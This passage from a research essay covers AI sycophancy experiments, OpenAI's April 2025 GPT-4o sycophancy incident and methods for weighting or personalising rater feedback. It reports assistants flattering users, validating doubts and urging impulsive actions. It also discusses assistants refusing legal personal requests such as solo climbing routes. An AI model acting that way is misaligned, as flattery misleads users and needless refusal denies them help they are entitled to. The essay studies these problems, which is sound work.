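
People's dislike of criticism was also fairly mild. Since a gain of 0.46 points was a 9% increase, the figures imply that the critical chatbot scored about 5 out of 7 for quality, even though it was instructed to find every user morally in the wrong.

The main limitation for judging considered endorsement is that all the measurements came straight after a single exchange. Participants preferred answers that made them less willing to apologise. Many of us would think worse of those answers for that reason, but nobody later asked the participants whether they agreed. A woman who refuses to apologise to her sister might regret it within days, or she might be glad for years that someone told her she had done nothing wrong.

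Quarrels are also poor examples of self-regarding matters. The sister-in-law has a stake in whether the man apologises, so if a flattering answer makes him less likely to do so, there is an objection to it whether or not he would endorse it. The advice requests are no better. Cheng and colleagues kept only clusters of questions that were personal and had no objective answer. They dropped, for example, questions about hygiene and sleep schedules, which would have been more self-regarding than most of what remained.

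### Decisions about one's own money and plans

Other experiments come closer to private choices. Maier and colleagues gave people a chance to win £97 and asked them to decide in advance how they would split it between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

People rated the model's advice about 0.9 standard deviations higher for quality than the human advice, a big difference in an experiment of this kind, and found the model more rational and trustworthy. The model also wrote far more, at 525 words per conversation compared with 65 from human advisers. But the differences in average donations were not statistically significant. People gave £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice. The experiment could easily have missed small effects, because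 its results are compatible with the model having lowered donations by as much as £10.

So high ratings don't necessarily mean that advice changed a decision. The ratings may still have been sound, because the model gave more facts about the charity and more reasons for its suggestions, and a person can reasonably value a clear explanation that doesn't change her plans.

The model also seems to have adapted to the people it advised. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. An assistant might have a lot of information about the charity and give a firm answer when asked alone, but still tell a user roughly what she was already inclined to do.

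Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the strongest evidence against the worry about flattery. They had 1,500 people make decisions from a set of 30 tasks, some of which affected only the person choosing. The tasks included dividing savings between investments, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI model or didn't, and then decided. This design includes the no-chat comparison that the experiments on quarrels lacked.

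The model was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. But talking to it moved people away from their leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the opposite. The most likely explanation is that even a one-sided adviser mentions things the user hadn't thought of. People became slightly more accurate on tasks with right answers, and when a task depended on their own preferences, they became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves.

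A second version of the model, instructed to flatter more, moved people less far from their initial leanings. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but they compared flattery with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of flattery with a larger amount. People may well like some validation but find more of it tiresome. It probably also matters that people whose own conduct is being judged have more to gain from a favorable judgment than people choosing investments.

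These results are not clearly good news for private choices. If people who lean in opposite directions both move towards the middle, some may be learning from the conversation, but others may be losing an unusual preference that suited them. A climber who wanted a hard winter route but settles for a popular one after talking to an assistant might have learned something about avalanches, or she might just have absorbed what most people would do. We couldn't tell which from her confidence straight afterwards.

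There is little evidence about what happens later. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Luettgau and others which, according to its title, found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that it "does not improve their well-being". Well-being is useful to measure, but it differs from endorsement, since someone can stand by a decision to look after a sick parent even if it makes her less happy.

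### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Experiments with paid participants can't show what happens when a company trains a popular assistant on its users' reactions. OpenAI found out by accident in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's replies were aimed at pleasing users, not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

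OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, it said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, among other things, so the buttons probably contributed to the sycophancy but may not have caused it alone.

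OpenAI's user test before release was also misleading. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April, it had concluded that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

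OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This may mean that users liked the flattery at first and then thought better of it, but OpenAI didn't report that the people who had pressed thumbs-up were the ones who later objected.

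Another possible explanation doesn't require anyone to change their mind. A user rates one answer at a time, and a single compliment on a poem is pleasant. But if every poem she writes gets the same compliment, she can no longer tell from it which poems are good. She could sincerely approve of each answer and still dislike the assistant that her approvals produced. Asking her about a whole week's conversations might reveal this, but asking her to reflect on the first compliment for a week wouldn't.

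Users would also differ in what they objected to. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". Some people might prefer the warmer assistant even after long reflection, so the pooled thumbs-up data could have matched one group's considered wishes but not another's.

### Coming back and being satisfied

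Companies also learn from what people do. OpenAI's tests with users covered usage patterns as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices. Cheng and colleagues draw a comparison with social media, whose history they think shows that developers should look beyond immediate satisfaction. A platform that chooses posts by how long people look at them will favor posts that hold their attention. Someone may spend an hour on posts that make him angry, yet say in a survey that he would rather have seen something else. His engagement (what he clicks on, watches or returns to) then conflicts with his stated preference, and the platform could correct some of its mistakes by asking users what they prefer.

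In the experiments on flattery, asking people what they thought of the answers would not have helped. People who were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot also said its answers were better. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, people enjoyed the extra-flattering model less and were also somewhat less willing to use it again. Survey answers are therefore no substitute for considered endorsement when people give them at the same moment, and in the same mood, as the behaviour they are meant to check.

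Engagement is especially hard to interpret on private matters. The climber might return to an assistant every evening because its advice is excellent, because everyone else calls her reckless, or because its last plan was so vague that she has more questions. Good advice may also reduce engagement, since she might need only one visit to get a good route description.

### Whether reflection has authority

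After the update, OpenAI wrote that user feedback is critical but that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". This is hard to dispute if users are pressing thumbs-up on false statements. It is more troubling when the feedback concerns how somebody runs her own life, because the company would then be deciding which of her reactions express what she really wants. We need a reason to think the climber's later choice is better than her first before we let a developer discount the first.

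One good reason to give her second opinion more weight is that she may have learned something. If she picks a plan and then discovers that it lists the sunset an hour late, her first opinion was based on a mistake. She would agree, so nobody has to impose a standard on her.

The passage of time alone is a weaker reason to trust a later judgement. Suppose two climbers follow the same plan on the same slope, and an avalanche hits only one. That climber will probably condemn the plan and the other may recommend it to friends, though it was equally reckless for both. Their later judgements mostly reflect how things turned out. People also come to accept what they can't change, so a climber who stayed at home may decide she never much wanted to go.

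The answer can also shape the later judgement. If an assistant persuades the climber to give up climbing, she may later be grateful for the advice, even though she might have been appalled by it had the assistant encouraged her to continue. If she would endorse either answer after receiving it, the developer can't use her endorsement to decide which one to give. The experiments on quarrels suggest this could happen, since a short conversation changed how far people thought they were in the right.

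Even careful reflection can go wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn thinks hard about whether to report Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has been taught that he should, and he writes a letter reporting him. Then he remembers their friendship and tears it up. His affection was a better guide than his principles, which came from a society that kept slaves. Somebody who grew up believing that pleasure is shameful might likewise enjoy a novel and disapprove of it on reflection, and it isn't obvious that an assistant should favor the disapproval over the enjoyment.

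These are serious objections to treating reflection as a final authority, but they don't give first reactions any authority either. A developer who trains on thumbs-up data has also chosen which of the user's judgements to count, in this case the quick ones that are easy to collect. If a user tells the assistant on Monday to be ruthless about her manuscript and gives its criticism a thumbs-down on Tuesday, acting on the rating means ignoring her request. Here her considered judgement came first, and it has a strong claim to be followed because it is her own instruction and she can withdraw it.

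An appeal to reflection becomes paternalistic when a person knows the relevant facts but someone else's prediction of what she would think replaces what she says now. An assistant that tells the climber about the early sunset, or asks whether she has considered turning back at noon, gives her something to reflect on and leaves the decision to her. If it withholds the route because people like her tend to regret such climbs, it replaces her judgement with a forecast of it. Mill drew a similar line between warning and restraint in his example of the unsafe bridge.

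The developer's interests make such forecasts less trustworthy. A company that fears bad publicity from a climbing accident has a reason to believe that climbers will be glad it refused, and a company that wants more traffic has a reason to believe that users really love compliments.

Flattery is an easier case than most because we can object to it without claiming to know anyone's true preferences. Somebody who asks whether she behaved badly usually wants an honest outside opinion, and an assistant that always tells her she didn't isn't giving her one. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the update. But there may be nothing comparable to be honest about on a question of taste. If a reader loves a sentimental poem today, the chance that it will embarrass her in ten years is a poor reason to give her a different one now.

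### What a good test would need

A better experiment would use people's own decisions and separate choices that mainly affect them from quarrels and other matters in which someone else has a claim. It would randomly assign people to receive flattering, candid or ordinary answers, or no advice. Those who received answers would rate them immediately, after a few days, and again after living with the decision.

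The researchers would have to distinguish regret from carelessness. Suppose 100 climbers compare an encouraging plan with a candid one, and 70 choose the encouraging plan. A month later, 20 of those 70 have switched to the candid plan, and 5 of the other 30 have switched the other way. If people were just inconsistent, about as many would have switched in each direction. The surplus of 15 is evidence that some people changed their minds, though it doesn't identify who did. A second group that repeated the comparison after an hour would show how much people switch with little time to reflect.

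Varying what people learn between ratings would also help. Some could get the facts that the first answer left out, while others simply wait. If only the better-informed group switched, the developer could put those facts in the original answer and wouldn't need to decide whether people's later preferences should override their earlier ones. To reduce the influence of luck, the researchers could ask for a second rating before the climb as well as after it. They should also ask whether people want the assistant to answer that way in future, since this encourages them to judge the advice rather than how the climb turned out.

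This would be easy to do for poems, because a reader can say the next day which one she kept. For dangerous choices, delayed ratings have a bias that no questionnaire can remove, because people who get home safely can report that they are glad they had the bold plan, but a climber who dies following it can't respond. Researchers would need accident records alongside the ratings, and even then they couldn't know whether the climber would have thought the risk worth taking.

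## Tests of weighting, splitting and personalising

Even if every rater picked the answer she would still endorse a year later, a developer would have to decide whose ratings should shape whose answers. A small example shows how much that decision matters.

Suppose 80% of people in one population prefer plain verse to ornate verse, and 40% do in another population of equal size. Across both populations, 60% prefer plain verse, so an assistant that gives everyone the same style can suit at most 60% of users. An assistant that writes plain verse for the first population and ornate verse for the second suits 70%. One that knows each person's taste can suit everyone.

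| Approach | First population suited | Second population suited | All users suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled answer (plain) | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| One answer, weighted heavily towards the second population (ornate) | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| One answer per population | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| One answer per person | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Weighting changes only whether the single answer suits people who prefer plain verse or people who prefer ornate verse. The assistant writes plain verse until the first population's share of the total weight falls below a quarter, and then switches to ornate verse.

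Splitting helps here because the two majorities disagree. If 55% of the second population preferred plain verse, both populations would get plain poems and the developer would gain nothing by separating them.

### Matching raters to users

Weighting is still worth doing when the raters don't resemble the users. Suppose 900 of 1,000 raters come from the second population, but users are split evenly between the two. Only 44% of the raters then prefer plain verse, so the pooled answer is ornate and suits 40% of users. The developer can correct this by counting each rater from the first population five times (0.5/0.1) and each rater from the second about 0.56 times (0.5/0.9). The share preferring plain verse returns to 60%, so the pooled answer is plain and suits 60% of users.

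*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends a procedure of this kind for subjective labels. The developer first consults social science research to find which characteristics affect people's willingness to rate and the ratings they give. She then records those characteristics for her raters, looks up the population's figures in a census or a good survey, and calculates weights that make the raters match the population. PAIR applies the weights by duplicating some ratings.

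The tests used labels for offensive language and hate speech in tweets, not assistants' answers. Models trained on unrepresentative pools predicted offensive language less well. Duplication improved their calibration (how closely predicted percentages match actual ones) without new ratings. The benefit for hate speech was harder to assess because few tweets contained it. However, calibration improved for both labels when the models trained on difficult tweets.

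However, duplicating ratings doesn't add people. In the example, 100 raters carry half the weight, and by a standard formula the 1,000 weighted raters are equivalent to only about 360 from a balanced sample. Weights also correct only for characteristics the developer has measured. If lovers of ornate verse are unusually keen to rate poems, and neither age nor education predicts who they are, the weighted pool will still contain too many of them.

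Organisers of citizens' assemblies solve a similar problem with sortition, a lottery that fills quotas for different kinds of people. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies sortition to raters in two ways. One method trains only on ratings from a panel that meets the quotas. The other keeps all the ratings but weights each rater by her chance of selection. If a panel of 100 needs 50 people from each population, a rater from the scarce first population has a 1 in 2 chance and a rater from the second has a 1 in 18 chance, so the first counts nine times as much, the same ratio as before.

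Sana and colleagues compared the resulting models with a list of 75 principles drawn from a representative American public. The panel ranked first under all six aggregation methods they tried, even though using it meant discarding data, and weighting consistently did better than not weighting. The differences were greater in larger models. This is good evidence that a developer can bring an assistant closer to a particular public. But the list itself combines many people's views, so agreement with it is weak evidence that any one user gets the poem she wants.

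### Training on each group's ratings

A developer who splits the data has to find groups whose tastes differ enough to change which answer is best. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences among 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. The prompts were about gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering so that raters would see some objectionable ones.

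Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than distances on the five-point scale. Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven language models on different groups' ratings. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3 to 4 percentage points lower for toxicity than copies trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were about 5 points higher for copies trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and for copies trained on white participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

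So the choice of raters affected the assistant's behaviour, but members of the same group also disagreed a good deal with one another. Their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A woman who used the women's assistant would therefore get an average of women's rather different views.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the answers by one standard. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, which makes it a reasonable judge of toxicity. But nobody asked conservative participants whether they preferred the assistant that had learned from conservatives, so we know that splitting changes the answers but not whether it improves them for the people in each group.

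Ali and colleagues also varied the rating scale, which mattered less than how they handled disagreement. Training on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242 relative to an untrained model, compared with 0.225 for a three-point scale and 0.198 for a two-point scale.

| What the developer keeps when raters disagree | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
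| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agree | 0.039 |

The last method did badly at least partly because it discards most of the data, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. The amount of data can't explain the whole pattern, though, because averages did much better than majority votes or first ratings, and all three leave one rating per answer. The weaker result for majority votes matters because, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent projects reduce their raters' judgements to a majority vote before training.

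Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that developers should preserve. The close result for averaging suggests only that developers should keep track of how strongly raters object. If two people find an answer harmless and a third finds it vile, her objection affects the average but not the majority vote. This supports better pooling on toxicity, where nearly everyone wants less, but it doesn't help with the poem, where readers want opposite things.

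### Protecting the worst-served group

A group can be so small that a single reward hardly reflects it. In the opening example, the pooled share of 60% is 20 points from each population's own figure. If a population supplies a share η of the ratings and its figure differs from everyone else's by d, the pooled figure differs from the population's own by (1 − η) × d. If the second population had supplied only a tenth of the ratings, the pooled share would be 76%, 36 points from its own 40%.

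Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this distance into an impossibility result for a single reward. They compare two assistants by a group's own reward, one trained for that group alone and one trained on the pooled ratings. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that the pooled assistant falls short by at least

C × ε × (1 − η)

Here ε (epsilon) measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of the other groups, and C depends on the penalty for drift and on how the reward model represents answers. As long as ε is above zero, more ratings won't eliminate the loss, and the guaranteed loss is greater for smaller and more distinctive groups. The theorem doesn't show that the loss is large in practice, and it doesn't cover groups whose preferences aren't distinctive.

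Their remedy is max-min training, which maximises the reward of whichever group the assistant serves worst. To form the groups, they start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts her choices. They refit each model to its own raters, reassign everybody, and repeat until the groups stop changing. This grouping doesn't require anyone to state an age or a religion. Then they train the assistant in small steps, each time finding the group with the lowest reward and adjusting the assistant to raise that reward.

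In the example with two equal populations, max-min training would give up some overall satisfaction for equality. If the assistant writes plain verse with probability p, it suits a share 0.2 + 0.6p of the first population and 0.6 − 0.2p of the second. The smaller share is largest at p = 0.5, where both are 50%. Compared with always writing plain verse, this raises the share in the worse-served population from 40% to 50% but lowers the average over all users from 60% to 50%.

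Chakraborty and colleagues got better results in their first experiment because their groups' wishes were compatible, unlike wishes for the same poem to be plain and ornate. Of the simulated preferences, 80% favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

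In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward predicted the choices of both fairly well (67% and 70%). With ten majority raters for every minority rater, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. GPT-4 also compared the trained assistants' answers with the original model's, using three pairs of groups. By the minority's standards, answers from max-min training won 56% to 60% of comparisons, while answers from training on the single reward learned from the ten-to-one data won 45% to 46%. The majority also did slightly better under max-min training on each pair.

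These results rest on 50 test prompts and a language model's estimate of what each group would like. The method also has to compare one group's reward with another's, but ratings determine only the differences between scores within a group, so they can't establish which group is worst off. That depends on where the developer chooses to start each group's scale.

### A reward for each person

The simplest way to personalise would be to train a separate reward model on each user's ratings, but no user will supply thousands of them. *LoRe* (2025) introduces a cheaper method, low-rank reward modelling, in which everyone shares a few components and differs only in how much weight they give to each:

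r_n(y) = w_n1 × v_1(y) + w_n2 × v_2(y) + … + w_nK × v_K(y)

Here r_n(y) is person n's reward for answer y, v_1 to v_K are the shared components, and w_n1 to w_nK are that person's weights. Suppose there are two components, simplicity and ornament. The plain poem scores 3 for simplicity and 0 for ornament, and the ornate poem scores 0 and 3. Ann's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so her rewards are 2.4 for the plain poem and 0.6 for the ornate one, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 86% chance that she will pick the plain poem. Ben's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the chance that he will pick it is 14%.

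The developer has to learn both the components and the weights from people's choices. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, who builds on the method, gives the loss function, which amounts to minimising

− Σ ln σ(r_n(i) − r_n(j))

The sum runs over all comparisons in which a person n picked answer i over answer j. This is the ordinary loss for a pooled reward, except that each comparison uses the weights of the person who made it. With only one component, and a weight of 1 for everybody, it gives an ordinary pooled reward.

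For a new user, the developer keeps the components fixed and fits only that user's weights. With six components, that means estimating six numbers, and Freedman reports that Shenfeld and others needed as few as ten comparisons for this in a 2025 study. The comparisons have to be well chosen, because if all ten are about poems, they may reveal nothing about how the user weighs danger against adventure, and the assistant would have little basis for planning her climb.

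LoRe can also be too restrictive because it doesn't allow negative weights. If one component measures solemnity, the lowest weight it can have for a reader who can't stand solemn verse is zero, which treats that reader as indifferent. Freedman allows negative weights for this reason. The components are also unlabelled. Training finds the dimensions that best explain people's choices, and a developer has to work out afterwards what they mean, if they mean anything simple.

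In its own evaluation, LoRe predicted preferences more accurately than competing methods, both for people in the training data and for new users, and kept working as the number of users grew. Freedman's experiment better shows what a handful of ratings might achieve, although its raters were simulated. She described answers by six moral dimensions, such as care, loyalty and purity, and created raters who weighted them differently. After she fitted each rater's weights (from 20 comparisons each, in the cases she illustrates), the personal rewards ordered pairs of new answers correctly 86% to 91% of the time. Real people would be harder to predict, because these raters' preferences were weighted sums of the six dimensions and the model was given each answer's position on all six.

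### Juries of reward models

Freedman uses the personal rewards to choose a single answer by vote, rather than to give each person her own. A language model writes several candidate answers. Each member of a jury of personal reward models represents one rater and ranks the candidates, and a voting rule picks the winner.

A pooled reward also combines people's preferences, in effect by a Borda count, but with a jury, a developer can see who the members were and how each one voted, and can change the voting rule without retraining anything. Freedman favours instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the least popular candidate in each round. The result doesn't change when the language model adds a near-copy of an existing answer.

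Freedman tested juries of 30 simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed the centuries, the rules agreed in only one of three. On marriage, the mixed jury most often chose one answer under instant-runoff and plurality voting, and a different one under the Borda and Copeland rules. Freedman set each century's moral weights by hand, so the experiment doesn't show what real 16th-century jurors would have thought. But it shows that the choice of rule can decide the outcome when people are deeply divided.

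For a private matter, the bigger problem is that a jury still gives one answer for all users. In the opening example, that answer can suit at most 60% of users, however well the 30 jurors deliberate about the poem. The method would work better with the user as the only juror. If the developer has already fitted her personal weights, it can rank the candidate answers by her reward alone and use the full jury only for questions that affect other people.

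Freedman designed the system mainly to keep up with changing values. In each period, new jurors join and the oldest leave. If the population's values shift by at most δ (delta) per period and the jury covers the last ω (omega) periods, she proves that old ratings add an error of at most (ω − 1) × δ / 2. For a jury covering five periods, the error can be up to 2δ. Covering fewer periods reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors to represent the public.

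### Whom to ask

Even ten comparisons per person is a lot to collect from millions of users, so developers may let a language model guess most people's preferences from their profiles and ask the people themselves only now and then. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider how to spend a limited number of questions. Their method estimates the value of asking person i about comparison j as roughly

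expected error removed × priority of person i × (quality for person i + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Quality runs from 0 to 1 and measures how accurately the training data represent a person so far. The setting ρ (rho) controls how much extra weight the method gives to questions for badly represented people. At ρ = 1 it gives none, while at ρ = −5 a question to somebody with a quality of 0.8 counts about 56% more than an equally informative question to somebody at 0.9. The method asks the most valuable question, updates the estimate for that person, and repeats this until the budget runs out.

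Ding and colleagues tested their method on four collections of simulated people. They revealed the true answer for 20% of the comparisons, used a model's guesses for the rest, and trained assistants on the mixture. Their method recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that came from knowing every answer, compared with 50% to 59% for the best competing method.

These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the method beat that rival by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on the underlying measure of accuracy. The developer's priorities had much less effect on the assistant than on the data. Doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of the people raised the quality of their data by 9 to 10 points and left less for everybody else. After training, four settings of the priorities produced results within 0.13 points of one another in the two collections where Ding and colleagues checked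 this.

Thirteen people also ranked answers from four of the assistants without knowing which was which. The new method's average rank (2.30, where 1 is best) was about the same as the assistant trained on all the true answers (2.31) and better than random questioning (2.75). But the assistant trained on all the true answers ranked first 38% of the time, compared with 27% for the new method. The judges were assessing whether an answer suited a person described to them, so they had to guess what someone else would prefer.

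### Learning from anonymous ratings

LoRe requires a record of which rater made which choice, which a company may have deleted or promised not to keep. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of the variation in taste can be recovered without that record. For each comparison, the method subtracts a numerical description of the rejected option from that of the preferred one, which gives an arrow pointing towards what the rater liked. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the few directions along which the arrows vary most.

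In the example of the divided poetry readers, 60 arrows would point towards plain verse and 40 towards ornate. An ordinary pooled reward keeps only the difference, a surplus of 20 for plain verse. Principal component analysis can recover the line along which the readers disagree, and the method treats each end of that line as a possible taste. A new user's choices then determine how much weight each end gets.

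Kalra and colleagues tried this on simulated driving and robot tasks, with simulated users who each cared about one goal. In a task where a robot arm could reach for several targets, a single reward correctly predicted new choices 55% of the time and the anonymous method 94%. In a kitchen with four possible jobs, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle, the figures were 55% and 72%, and a version given the raters' identities reached 78%.

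Better predictions didn't always lead to better behaviour. When the kitchen robot acted on these rewards, it did the job its user wanted 0% of the time with the single reward, 5% with the anonymous method and 66% with identities. Yet the anonymous method had predicted choices only six points less accurately than the method with identities. This is a reason for caution about studies of personalised assistants that report only how well a reward model predicts ratings. None of these tasks involved language, so it is hard to say whether an assistant would show the same drop.

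### Real and simulated users

The studies differ a good deal in how much they involved actual people.

| What the developer did | Whose preferences it learned | How the researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Drew a representative panel | Real raters | Agreement with principles from a representative US public |
| Trained on separate groups | 1,095 real raters | Scores from a language model |
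| Raised the worst-served group's reward | Simulated people | Automatic measures, and choices by a language model |
| Held votes among personal rewards | Simulated people | Accuracy on the simulated people's rankings |
| Chose whom to ask | Simulated people | Mostly predictions of simulated choices, plus 13 human judges |
| Learned from anonymous ratings | Simulated users | Predictions and success in simulated tasks |

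Experiments with real raters showed gains in representing a public and in changing an assistant's tone. Gains for minorities and individuals matter most on questions of taste, but the evidence for them comes almost entirely from simulations. Researchers give simulated people tidy preferences in advance, so recovering those preferences shows that a method works when its assumptions hold. No one in these six experiments used an assistant trained on their own ratings and compared it with one trained on pooled ratings.

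### The case for personal preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should personalise anyway, because a pooled reward serves an "average user" who matches no real person well. A user in the minority on several dimensions, such as formality and level of detail, gets an answer that is wrong for them on all of those dimensions.

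In the poem example, plain verse suits 60% of users perfectly, so the claim that the average suits nobody is too strong. The claim becomes more plausible as the number of dimensions grows. If users split 60/40 on each of three unrelated matters of style, an assistant that follows the majority on all three matches every preference of only about 22% of users (0.6³).

Gârbacea also argues from fairness and autonomy. Pooled ratings come mostly from educated, Western speakers of English, and personalising would let other users depart from those raters' norms without explaining themselves in every prompt. She cites improvements of 15% to 30% over unpersonalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised writing and similar tasks. She expects personalising to help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off.

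That last claim holds only if the assistant learns people's tastes accurately, which is hard with sparse data. Suppose a user from the first population picks the poem she prefers 70% of the time. If the assistant goes by the majority of her first three ratings, it will identify her taste correctly about 78% of the time. Ignoring her ratings and giving her plain verse would do slightly better, because 80% of her population prefers it. With five ratings, the assistant would be right about 84% of the time.

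Gârbacea replies that methods which learn from few examples reduce the data each user has to supply. A developer can also combine personal and pooled ratings. If the assistant starts from the 80% figure, the estimated chance that the user prefers plain verse falls to about 63% after she picks an ornate poem once, and to about 42% after she does so twice.

The same calculation partly addresses the worry about stereotyping. An assistant that gives a user plain verse because of her nationality is applying other people's tastes to her, and the disagreement within Ali and colleagues' groups suggests how often it would be wrong. The harm is small if two choices of her own outweigh her nationality, but greater if the developer never collects any or uses a language model to make up her ratings from a short profile. Grouping people by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, avoids demographic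 labels, though the assistant can't place a newcomer in a group until she has made some choices.

Privacy is harder to protect. Gârbacea acknowledges that a system could infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from apparently innocent preferences. She recommends collecting as little data as possible, letting users inspect and delete their profiles, and using techniques such as federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everybody's data in one place. A LoRe profile is small enough to keep on the user's own phone, but even a few numbers can still be revealing if one of them correlates with religious belief. Anonymous training protects the people who supplied the original ratings, but a new user still has to disclose her own choices.

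Flattery is a problem for any reward based on immediate ratings, since people in experiments rated flattering advice above critical advice. Personalising could make it worse, because the assistant would learn how much praise each user enjoys and which arguments persuade them. Gârbacea first replies that pooled training also manipulates people, by pushing everyone towards the majority's norms. This doesn't answer the objection, because an assistant trained on pooled ratings is much less able to exploit one person's insecurities. Her proposal to let users override what the system has learned is more helpful, since a user's standing request for harsh criticism could then outrank a later thumbs-down.

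Critics also fear that personalised assistants will entrench people's views by feeding them more of what they already like. Gârbacea takes this seriously, but points out that pooled models also narrow opinion. She cites a 2026 study in which essays that stayed neutral on a contested question became nearly 70% more common after people used language models extensively. She proposes satisfying users' preferences subject to a minimum of variety, while keeping facts and safety rules the same for everyone.

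An assistant that writes poems might occasionally offer an ornate one to a reader who usually likes plain verse. This would do her little harm, and without it the assistant would never find out that her taste had changed. Old preferences could do more harm in planning a climb. If the assistant learned when she was 25 that she likes exposed routes, it may still suggest them when she is 40, has a small child and would rather be home by dark. She can easily correct it if she knows it is still using choices she made 15 years earlier.

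## Scoping: which questions pooled ratings should settle

Weighting, splitting and personalising all change whose ratings shape an answer. With scoping, the developer can keep the same raters and limit which questions their ratings settle. For example, strangers' ratings might settle whether a climbing plan gives the right time for sunset, but not whether anyone should climb.

### Three ways to limit what ratings decide

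The bluntest way to limit which questions pooled ratings settle is by topic. The developer lists kinds of private choice, such as which legal sport to take up or what style a poem should have, and leaves them to the user. If a competent adult asks for a route for a solo winter trip, the assistant helps her, even if most raters would have preferred that it refuse.

If a developer deletes the raters' verdicts on climbing, the reward model will still score answers about it. If raters liked refusals to questions about fasting or fast motorcycles, the model may well give a high score to refusing a climber too. The developer has to replace the missing ratings with something, such as a rule that a refusal never outscores a competent plan for a legal climb. Ratings could still help in choosing between two plans.

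Scoping by topic is also crude, because a question about whether to attempt a climb involves both facts about snow and a choice about how to live. Scoping by aspect separates the two. Raters judge accuracy, clarity and information about risk, but not whether the climber should go. The developer has to choose the aspects carefully, because a refusal such as "I can't help with that" is accurate and clear, and could win on both counts unless raters also judged how fully each answer met the request.

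Somebody still has to decide how much each aspect counts. Say that people who know mountains give a bold plan 4 for getting the climber to the summit and 1 for its safety margin, and give a cautious plan 3 for each. If w is the weight on the safety margin, the totals are

bold plan = 4 + w

cautious plan = 3 + 3w

The cautious plan wins when w is above 0.5. A pooled reward in effect applies the same w to everyone. With scoping, the raters would supply the four scores, and the climber would set w by telling the assistant how much risk she accepts.

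Coyne cites experiments in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than overall ratings. But separate ratings may not entirely exclude a rater's disapproval. A rater who thinks solo climbing is immoral can give a climbing plan a low score for clarity, and how many warnings the plan needs is partly a matter of opinion.

The developer can also change the question. Suppose 100 raters see the route. If the developer asks "Would you want this for yourself?", 70 say no because they don't want to climb alone in winter. If it asks "Should any adult be able to get this?", 75 say yes, including at least 45 of those 70. A reward based on the first question would teach the assistant to withhold the route, and one based on the second would teach it to help.

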